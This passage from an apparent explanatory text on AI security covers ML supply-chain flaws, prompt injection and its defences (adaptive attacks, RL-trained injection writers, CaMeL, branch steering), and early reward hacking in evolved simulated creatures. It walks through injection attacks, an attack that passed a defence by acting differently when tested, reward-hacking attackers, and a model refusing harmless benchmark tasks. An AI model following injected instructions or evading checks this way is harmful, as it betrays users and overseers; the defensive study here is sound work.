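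Stevens and colleagues argue that such bugs are more powerful than adversarial examples. An altered photo affects only the decision about that photo, while a memory error triggered by one upload could also corrupt the data for other people's photos. Xiao and colleagues noticed that bugs can also aid data poisoning. Some image files looked different in the framework than in an ordinary image viewer, so a person checking the training set might see a harmless picture while the model trained on a different image.

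The usual tools are not very good at finding errors inside a model's calculations. Many fuzzers favour inputs that take a new path through the code, but almost every image passes through the same layers in the same way. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,049 vulnerabilities in this kind of software and also found them harder to detect and fix. Still, a patch can remove the flaw once someone has found the faulty line.

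### Model files that run code

The file that stores a model's weights can also contain code. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Those instructions can call almost any Python function, including functions that run commands on the computer. Loading a pickle file from a stranger can therefore run a program the stranger wrote, and the model may still work normally afterwards. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011.

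Engineers nevertheless exchange models this way because it is convenient. The largest site for doing so is Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). AI agents broke into the site's own servers that July. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle files on the site that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control. One study it cites found that the rate of malicious uploads had risen fivefold in a year.

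In September 2022, Hugging Face released Safetensors, a safer format that stores only the weights and so contains no code to run. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues still found pickle files in 44.9% of the repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The repositories with pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month, 1.7 billion of them from repositories that also offered a Safetensors version. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 (9.3%). The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the earlier one includes older models, but they suggest that most new models use safer formats. However, one of the recent pickle files, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

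Hugging Face scans pickle files and warns users about suspicious ones. A scanner has to distinguish function calls that carry out an attack from those that rebuild the model normally, but the same function can do both. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models in a test by Qin and colleagues. Users who see false alarms this often may well stop taking the warnings seriously.

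Another defence is to let a file call only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, now the main framework, has done this by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 repositories offering only pickle files contained a model that would not load under this restriction. Some libraries turn the restriction off so their models keep working. Both research teams have built better tools. The loader from Kellas and colleagues blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. Qin and colleagues' scanner caught all 92 malicious models in its test and raised false alarms on 0.7% of harmless files. Both tools were tested on known kinds of attack, and attackers have not yet had much time to adapt.

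### Compromised packages

Programmers install much of their software from public indexes such as PyPI, where anyone can upload a Python package. In December 2022 an attacker used this to reach people using PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions released daily. These builds needed a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch project kept on its own index. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the standard installer gave PyPI's version priority.

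According to PyTorch's statement, the false package collected details of the computer, up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and the keys used to log in to other machines, and sent them to the attacker. The attack affected people who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December, but not users of the stable version. PyTorch renamed its package and put a dummy on PyPI to prevent a repeat. The attack was a hack in Schneier's sense because the installation program only followed its rules, and the attacker needed no mistake in PyTorch's own code.

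On 24 March 2026 an attacker compromised LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. Two versions on PyPI contained code that stole login keys, cloud and database passwords, and cryptocurrency wallets. The package had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, though most downloads in a month would have been of other versions. According to Trend Micro, the theft was discovered because a bug made the malicious code keep starting new copies of itself until the computer crashed. Without the bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

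In both cases, the attackers used AI projects as a convenient way to steal keys and passwords, which are valuable whether or not the victim's computer runs a model.

### Compute servers open to the internet

Training a large model takes a cluster, a group of connected computers that work together. Ray, a free program from the company Anyscale, runs the jobs that users submit and divides the work among these computers. Ray did not check who was submitting a job, because Anyscale expected users to keep it on a closed network. Many users left it reachable from the internet, where anyone could submit a job.

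Researchers reported this and four other vulnerabilities to Anyscale in late 2023. The company fixed the other four but disputed this one, saying that Ray was meant to run submitted code. As a result, the CVE catalogue marked the flaw as "disputed", and many security scanners ignored it. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported that attackers had been using the flaw for at least seven months. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, repeats Oligo's description of the attacks as the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in the infrastructure.

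Oligo found that the compromised servers exposed database passwords, keys to other machines, and access codes for accounts at OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. Most of the clusters it identified were already running cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave attackers remote control. A computer built for AI is well suited to mining and can cost up to $858,480 a year to rent. Oligo's estimate that the machines were worth almost a billion dollars is less reliable, because it covers computing power that attackers "might" have compromised and because Oligo sells protection against such attacks.

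The intruders had the access Schneier had imagined, to the models and everything around them. Oligo warned that they could alter or steal models, but it mainly documented mining and stolen credentials, and it gave no example of anyone changing a model's answers.

The flaw still had no patch in November 2025, when *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported that more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Only some of these were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys set up to attract attackers. A new group was finding open servers automatically and using Ray's own scheduling to run its mining program on every machine in a cluster. The group kept processor use to about 60% to avoid attention, and it shut down rival groups' miners.

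### Serving software and agents

More software comes between a finished model and its users. A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces, encrypting each one as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text of a piece but not necessarily its length. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers showed an eavesdropper could use these lengths to reconstruct answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The fault was in how the service transmitted the text, not in the cipher or the model, so fixing it required changing the transmission.

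Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses. One product they tested used generative AI to process videos and relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a package for reading video files. A malicious video could make the server send requests to internal machines that outsiders cannot normally reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation will limit the damage if someone finds another flaw in the package.

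New flaws keep turning up in this layer. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for building image-generation systems, which AI agents came across during a test of their hacking skills. The flaw let an attacker write a file anywhere on the server. Attackers can often use such a flaw to gain full control by replacing a file that the server later runs.

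Agents need still more software, including memory stores and tool servers. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) divides an agent system into seven layers and argues that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This follows partly from how the survey defines the layers, but it matters in practice. A company might train its model to refuse harmful requests and still connect it to an attacker's tool server, which secretly collects private data. Research on such risks is uneven. Chu sorted 116 papers by layer and by how quickly an attack takes effect, and only 6.3% of the resulting entries concerned slow attacks on the upper three layers, which cover coordination between agents, the supply of outside components, and oversight. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact share is uncertain.

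### What attackers do

These cases show that criminals exploit the surrounding software, but not how often they attack the learned part instead. In 2020 most companies did not expect attacks on the learned part. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, many of them in cybersecurity, health care or government. One security analyst said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box" (spearphishing is sending deceptive messages to a particular victim), and thought that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

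The interviewers also read out a list of attacks on such systems and asked which would do the most harm. Ten organisations chose data poisoning and six chose model theft. None chose flaws in software packages or attacks on the supply chain, the routes later used in the PyTorch and LiteLLM thefts. Many security analysts assumed that libraries from companies such as Google and Facebook had already been thoroughly tested.

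Interviews like these record what people fear, not what has happened to them. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than other security incidents. Yet researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on attacking and defending models in the six years to early 2021, according to *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021).

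*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. Most of the attacks researchers study depend on gradients, the slopes an attacker follows to fool a model. In a talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing pages, the fake websites that collect people's passwords. In July 2022 the model could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In 100 pages that did seem designed to fool it, the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, covering or stretching a company's logo.

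A stretched logo is an attack on the learned part of the system. The criminals showed the security company's model a picture that it was likely to get wrong, much as spammers had added good words to their messages. They did not break into the company's servers. The study is evidence that attackers prefer simple methods, but not that they prefer to attack the surrounding software, so it supports Schneier less than it first seems to.

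The sample was also limited to pages about which the detector was unsure. Gradient-based attacks often make a model confident in a wrong answer, and a page that did this would have passed as harmless and never reached the researchers. Incident databases similarly miss attacks that victims never notice. The talk ended with the admission "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

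Real attackers usually can't see a model's weights, which is one reason to doubt that they use gradient-based attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about systems that detect network intrusions. But an attacker can instead use trial and error, making random changes to a malicious file and keeping whichever work best, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes. An attacker who knows the subject may succeed even faster. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past detectors whose workings were hidden, the winning team relied only on its knowledge of phishing and needed 320 queries.

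Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team's basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when testers wrote the instructions on an image. Because a red team chooses its own targets, its experience shows what works but is only indirect evidence of what criminals do.

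Some flaws arise from how models and the code around them interact. Academic work often studies models in isolation, as Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, but a product may contain several models connected by ordinary code. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they report that vulnerabilities often came from the way this code combined the models' outputs. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next had to process data unlike any it had been trained on. Making each model more accurate did not fix the problem.

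### The case for attacking the model

Schneier saw advantages in attacking the learned part of a system. The attacker uses the system as intended, though for an unintended purpose, which is much safer than breaking into a computer. Someone who uploads an altered photo to a photo service is using it as any other user would, while an intruder on its servers has to get past other defences first and risks leaving evidence of a crime.

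This makes the label swap less convincing as an example. Changing two words in a database is easy, but only for someone who has already broken in. The photo service would then block every photo of a turtle and allow every photo of a gun. As Schneier says, the software would not detect the change, but users would soon notice it. Someone who only wants to post one forbidden photo would do better to alter the photo, or perhaps to break in and change the decision on that photo alone.

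Schneier also thought that attacks on models might scale better than ordinary hacking, in which attackers have to take on computers one at a time. An input that fools one copy of a model will fool every identical copy, and sometimes different models as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that handwritten jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, circulate widely on internet forums. People can reuse them without knowing how they work. But the Ray and LiteLLM attacks also scaled, so attacks on models no longer have a clear advantage in this respect. The second Ray campaign spread automatically, and anyone who installed the wrong version of LiteLLM received the malicious code.

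Ordinary software and learned parts differ more in how easily their owners can repair them. A company that finds its Ray server open to the internet can close the connection the same day, and a team worried about pickle files can require Safetensors. Evtimov and colleagues found that basic measures such as rejecting invalid inputs and patching are difficult to apply to learned parts. A program can check that an uploaded file is a valid image, but nobody has an exact rule for which valid images a model will get wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted text can produce any output and reveal any private information it has access to. Keeping every library up to date does not remove this weakness.

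Available remedies are not always used, however. Pickle files were still common more than ten years after the first warnings, and the number of Ray servers on the internet grew after Oligo publicised the attacks. Surrounding software can also make the learned component harder to attack. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's spam detection uses several layers, each combining learned and conventional methods, and delays its response so that spammers can't easily tell what worked. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers who knew every detail of a system seldom succeeded at the first attempt. They recommend that a system stop answering anyone who sends several suspicious inputs.

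Which part of a system attackers choose seems to depend mainly on what they want. Thieves looking for passwords or computing power have good reason to attack the software around the model, as they did with Ray and LiteLLM. Someone who wants a particular decision, such as getting an email past a filter, can often get it more easily from the model. Schneier predicted that most attacks would not target the model, but nobody has counted both kinds of attack on the same scale. He was probably wrong if every spam message written to get past a filter counts as an attack, though he was right almost by definition if only break-ins count.

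An attacker can also use the model to reach the software around it. In one Microsoft operation, testers sent an AI system prompts in a language with little training data and learned the names of some of its internal functions. They then used prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. When the script ran, it sent users' private data out of the system. The testers wrote all the prompts by hand.

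## Prompt injection and why the usual repair fails

The Microsoft testers could steal data because a language model may follow instructions in any text it reads. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Programmers found a dependable repair for it, but that repair does not work for language models.

### SQL injection and its repair

Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written shop website might ask for a customer's name and paste whatever the visitor types between the quotation marks of a ready-made command, roughly "show the orders of the customer called '…'". If the visitor types a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the name and the rest as part of the command. The visitor can then request everybody's orders.

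An attacker can use such a flaw to copy or change an entire database, or even run code on the server, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article is by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published it in December 2025.

The repair is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot where the name belongs, and the database parses it. The program then sends the name separately to fill the slot. The database doesn't parse the name as part of the command, so a quotation mark in the name is just another character. The repair works for every possible input, so nobody has to recognise malicious ones.

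### One stream of tokens

A language model has no such slot. Take David C's example of a recruitment program that asks a model to score job applications. The program joins the developer's instruction and the applicant's CV into one text and splits it into tokens, t₁ to tₙ. From these the model calculates

P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

The model processes the developer's instruction and the applicant's CV as tokens in the same calculation. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". If the applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, that sentence can affect the answer just as the developer's instruction does.

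Developers try to add the missing separation by putting special markers around the user's request or the outside text, and training the model to give some parts priority over others. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes the model likely to respect them. A database keeps commands and values apart by a fixed rule, but a model has learned to do so, and an attacker can look for inputs on which the learned behaviour fails, as with adversarial examples.

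### From a name to attacks on deployed assistants

In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". A Twitter user wrote of "prompt injection" the same month, and the programmer Simon Willison popularised the term in September. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he chose it because the mistake was the same as in SQL injection. In the early examples, users typed the attack themselves, for instance by telling a translation program to ignore its task and write something silly.

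Kai Greshake and colleagues described a more serious version, indirect prompt injection, in February 2023. The attacker, without interacting with the assistant, leaves instructions in a web page or document that it will later read for somebody else. This makes the user the person at risk. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

More cases followed as companies connected assistants to private data. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft had already patched the flaw and knew of no affected customers. That October OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, and users soon posted successful injections. Fortune (2025) reported that one hid "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons. The makers of the Brave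 browser, who had found a flaw in Perplexity's Comet, warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to such attacks, according to Fortune.

Nothing was stolen in these demonstrations, but Chu counts ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability in a browser extension for Claude, as one sign that attackers are actively exploiting agents and the components around them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers had found injected instructions on public web pages by April 2026.

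### A theft through a mail assistant

Imagine an assistant that can read, search and send a person's mail. One morning its user asks for a summary of the unread messages.

1. The model asks for the unread messages, and the surrounding program adds their text to its input.
2. One message comes from an attacker. It contains a passage, written for the assistant, that gives a plausible reason to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address.
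3. The model treats the passage as part of its task and asks to search for the documents and send them.
4. The program checks that the assistant has permission to search and send. It does, so the program carries out both requests.
5. The model writes the summary, perhaps without mentioning the documents.

The attacker needed no password and no bug in the mail software. The mail server received an ordinary message from the account's rightful owner. Only step 3, inside the learned part, went wrong, but a stranger still got private records, as at Equifax.

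This theft depends on the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication, which Willison has called the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three would prevent the theft, but a mail assistant that can't read strangers' messages or send anything is much less useful.

### Why it may be worse than SQL injection

A confused deputy is a program that someone without privileges can trick into using its own privileges for them. Security engineers can normally repair such a program. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because nothing inside it separates instructions from data, and that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete repair. Developers should assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools allow. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

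David C is also concerned because of the history of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. After a decade of breaches, safer defaults made these attacks rare. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of application, and he fears a similar wave of prompt injection attacks.

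A model that processes everything as tokens can still learn to tell a request from a quotation, and current models usually do. The stronger argument is that this learned habit comes with no guarantee. It may fail on the one message an attacker has prepared, while the repair for SQL injection works every time. It is less clear whether a single attack does more damage through SQL injection or prompt injection. SQL injection can expose a whole database at once, whereas the harm from prompt injection depends on which tools the developers have connected.

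David C recommends a rule from an online discussion involving Willison: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger may do, so it could not search the user's mailbox. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. He warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

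### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have often tested defences on a fixed list of known injections. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead let the attacker adapt to each defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences of four types:

- **Wording.** Spotlighting marks off the outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. RPO adds a specially optimised prompt against jailbreaks.
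- **Training.** StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of injections, and Circuit Breakers trains it to resist jailbreaks.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to block suspicious text.
- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test to see whether the outside text changes the model's behaviour.

All the attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored their effects and varied the best candidates. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do, but this is unreliable for text because words can't change by tiny amounts. The second used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks. The third had a language model rewrite the most promising candidates over many generations. The fourth was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000. The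 team used one or two of these methods against each defence.

The table shows the rewriting search's results on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks. The search could make up to 800 attempts per case. The fixed attack is a standard text supplied with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
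|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in three quarters of cases, typically after about 58 attempts. A developer who ran only the fixed attack would have wrongly thought the model immune. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it almost halved the number of tasks the agent completed.

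Training models on known attacks did no better. Fixed attacks reportedly succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, and the search raised that rate to 96%. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every case tested, often by imitating a message from the developer. They also succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 98% of the time against RPO.

MELON runs the agent twice, first on the user's task and then with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the material rather than the user. When the search had a description of this defence, it found texts with instructions to take the harmful action only during the real task. Volkswagen's software beat the emissions test in a similar way, by behaving differently when it detected a test.

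As a group, the human contestants were the strongest attackers. In each of 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But individual attempts usually failed. When PromptGuard protected GPT-5 Mini, only about 1% of submissions worked.

A 1% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, at least one in a hundred would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Willison therefore calls blocking 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security.

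The experiments gave attackers an advantage, because the search could use the agent's output after each attempt and, with some filters, the detector's confidence score. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant sees much less, and repeated failures may attract attention. But an attacker can often practice on their own account with the same product, so a high success rate in the laboratory is still a serious warning.

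### Models trained to write injections

When reinforcement learning produces an injection, one learned system has found an exploit in another. Graham-Cumming's "evil" spam filter did something similar in 2004, but it only had to learn which words helped spam get through. An injection must make the agent call a particular tool with the right details, such as the attacker's address. Chen, Zhang and Tramer point out in *Learning to Inject* that random additions to a text almost never do this, so the attacker gets hardly any feedback to learn from.

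Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) overcame this problem in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Their attacker was a small language model with 8 billion weights. For each goal it wrote eight injections, and a program checked whether the target had carried out the requested action. Success earned a reward r of 1 and failure 0. Training then favoured the injections that did better than the rest of the group, using

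advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the others, so the attacker learns nothing. This happened nearly every time against well-defended models. The researchers therefore trained the attacker on an easy model and a hard one together, and gave it partial reward for beating only one. Tricks that worked on the easy model sometimes worked on the hard one too, and training could build on those.

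Before training, the small model's injections never worked on GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Claude 4 Sonnet in 100 test cases. After it was trained against each target, they succeeded in 98%, 72% and 77% of cases. Most were readable text that surrounded the attacker's request with polite or commanding sentences. The attacks did not always transfer to other models. The small model trained against GPT-4o succeeded in 56% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 1% against GPT-5. These models are no longer the newest, but the method needs only the target's responses, so attackers can repeat it on later ones.

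The attackers also hacked their rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded variety, their model changed capital letters or added irrelevant text instead of inventing new strategies. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, an attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times because this raised its score, although the repetition showed little about the defence. The researchers had to check the successful attacks by hand.

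Defenders can use the same method. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training an attacker against the company's own browser agent. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator and revise the text before using it. It can also read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. It found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one, the user's inbox contained a malicious email. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation in the user's name.

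OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. This training method resembles adversarial training for image classifiers. Other developers now test their defences this way. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes training a separate attacker for each defended model. In an example from *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model trained to resist injections withstood an attacker that had beaten the undefended version, but that was a single case.

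OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that a large public contest in 2026 produced successful injections against every frontier model tested.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Another approach assumes that some injections will fool the model and limits the consequences. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed pairing a privileged model, which has the tools but never sees outside text, with a quarantined model, which reads outside text but has no tools. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed this idea into CaMeL in 2025. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought it looked like "an important advance".

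Willison explains CaMeL with a user who wants to send Bob a reminder about a meeting, using the address in the latest email.

1. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program: fetch the email, have the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
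3. The interpreter records that the address came from an email and is therefore untrusted.
4. Before sending, the interpreter applies a security policy. It sends the reminder if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise asks for approval.

Steps 3 and 4 fix a weakness in Willison's original design, in which a malicious email could have made the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

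CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add an action to the plan, a property Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. The plan is complete before any outside text is read, just as the command in a parameterised query is complete before the data arrives. If the user asks for a summary of unread mail, the plan contains no step for sending anything, so the tax documents are not sent even if the malicious message fully controls the quarantined model's output.

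The guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second sent messages, and a third coordinated them. Each agent used CaMeL, though without extra security policies. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague, but the database contained an injected instruction. The coordinator put the summary, which included the injection, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

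Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter keeps any text that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. This applies the repair for SQL injection, separating instructions from data, to communication between agents. It was tested on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL |
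|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |

Claude Fable 5's completion rate fell less, from 91.1% to 84.4% with either version of CaMeL on the 45 tasks it did not refuse. It refused the other 52 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Across all five models tested, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and to zero with multi-CaMeL.

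Multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by about 21 percentage points and stopped no attack that would otherwise have succeeded. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and the results for GPT-5 Mini show that a zero success rate for those attacks can be weak evidence of security. The benefit of CaMeL is that its protection does not depend on which attacks somebody has tried.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to write its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can read an unexpected result and take another step, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already provides for it. It also handles requests such as "do what Julia asks in her email" badly, because the actions needed are described only in the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their experiments because such defences suit only a limited set of tasks, although their attacks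 were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept this limit and restrict agents to prevent them "from solving arbitrary tasks".

### What these limits leave exposed

CaMeL protects the list of actions better than the information that passes through them. A malicious email can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, such as one with the wrong bank account for an invoice, and the user may act on it. Security policies can stop some harmful uses of untrusted data, but somebody has to write and maintain them. If the system asks for approval too often, users may start approving everything.

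Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. A policy can restrict an action such as "send email to this address", but a click at a given point on the screen could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which the privileged model wrote a plan with many branches, covering situations such as a cookie notice blocking the page. A separate model looked at the screen, and its answers determined which branch the agent followed. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of ordinary computer tasks.

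Attackers could still influence the choice of branch. In one attack, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan allowed for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. It adds no action to the plan, so control-flow integrity does not prevent it.

A later defence, COBRA, adds further limits, including permissions that expire when the plan moves to another branch. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), the complete system blocked every attack in its test set. When the researchers switched off the protection aimed at each attack, 174 of 199 attacks succeeded. The added limits therefore matter, though the same researchers designed both the defence and the test.

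Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes labels a value as trusted even though it depends on untrusted data. For example, a program might set a variable to "yes" or "no" according to what an email says. Both words come from the trusted plan, but the email determines which one the program uses. Multi-CaMeL has the same weakness, so its guarantee holds fully only if the interpreter tracks such cases correctly. Programmers can patch this ordinary software flaw.

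## Learning programs that exploited flaws in their simulators, 1994 to 2020

Learned systems were exploiting mistakes in software decades before anyone gave one access to email. In the early 1990s Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, wanted simulated animals that could walk, swim and jump without anybody designing them. His creatures were made of connected blocks, and a small neural network turned their joints. Sims improved them with an evolutionary algorithm, described in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994). The program gave every creature in a population a score, called its fitness, and made the next generation by copying, altering and combining the highest scorers.

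Sims scored walking by a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the creatures evolved tall, stiff bodies and fell over, which turned the energy stored in their height into speed. Some somersaulted to keep moving. The simulated gravity worked correctly, but Sims had rewarded speed and assumed that a creature would have to walk to get it. He prevented this by giving each creature time to collapse before the measurement began.

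The swimmers exploited a real flaw in the software. A simulator calculates motion in short steps, and Sims first used the simplest method, which treats speed as constant within each step. This works for slow movements but adds energy to fast ones. For a weight bouncing on a spring, the method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²,

where Δt is the length of a step and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. If ωΔt is 0.01, the weight gains 0.01% per step, which is hard to notice. An oscillation thirty times as fast gains 9% per step. Some of Sims's creatures swam at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. The jumpers benefited from a mistake in the collision code. When two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, an error threw it into the air.

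Sims wrote that bugs like these "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". They were easy to spot in the animations, and his video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes some of the cheating as "bloopers".

### A bad score or a bug

Falling over and twitching both earned high scores without the skill Sims wanted, but they needed different repairs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a flawed reward from a flawed environment. If the simulator works as intended but the score rewards the wrong thing, the reward is flawed and engineers change the score. In a flawed environment, the score is reasonable but a glitch or missing rule lets the program earn it without meeting the challenge, so engineers change the simulator.

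Behaviour that depends on a simulator's bug usually fails in the physical world, while behaviour that exploits a flawed scoring rule may keep earning a high score there. A real swimmer would get no free energy from twitching, but a real robot shaped like a tower would still cover some ground by falling over.

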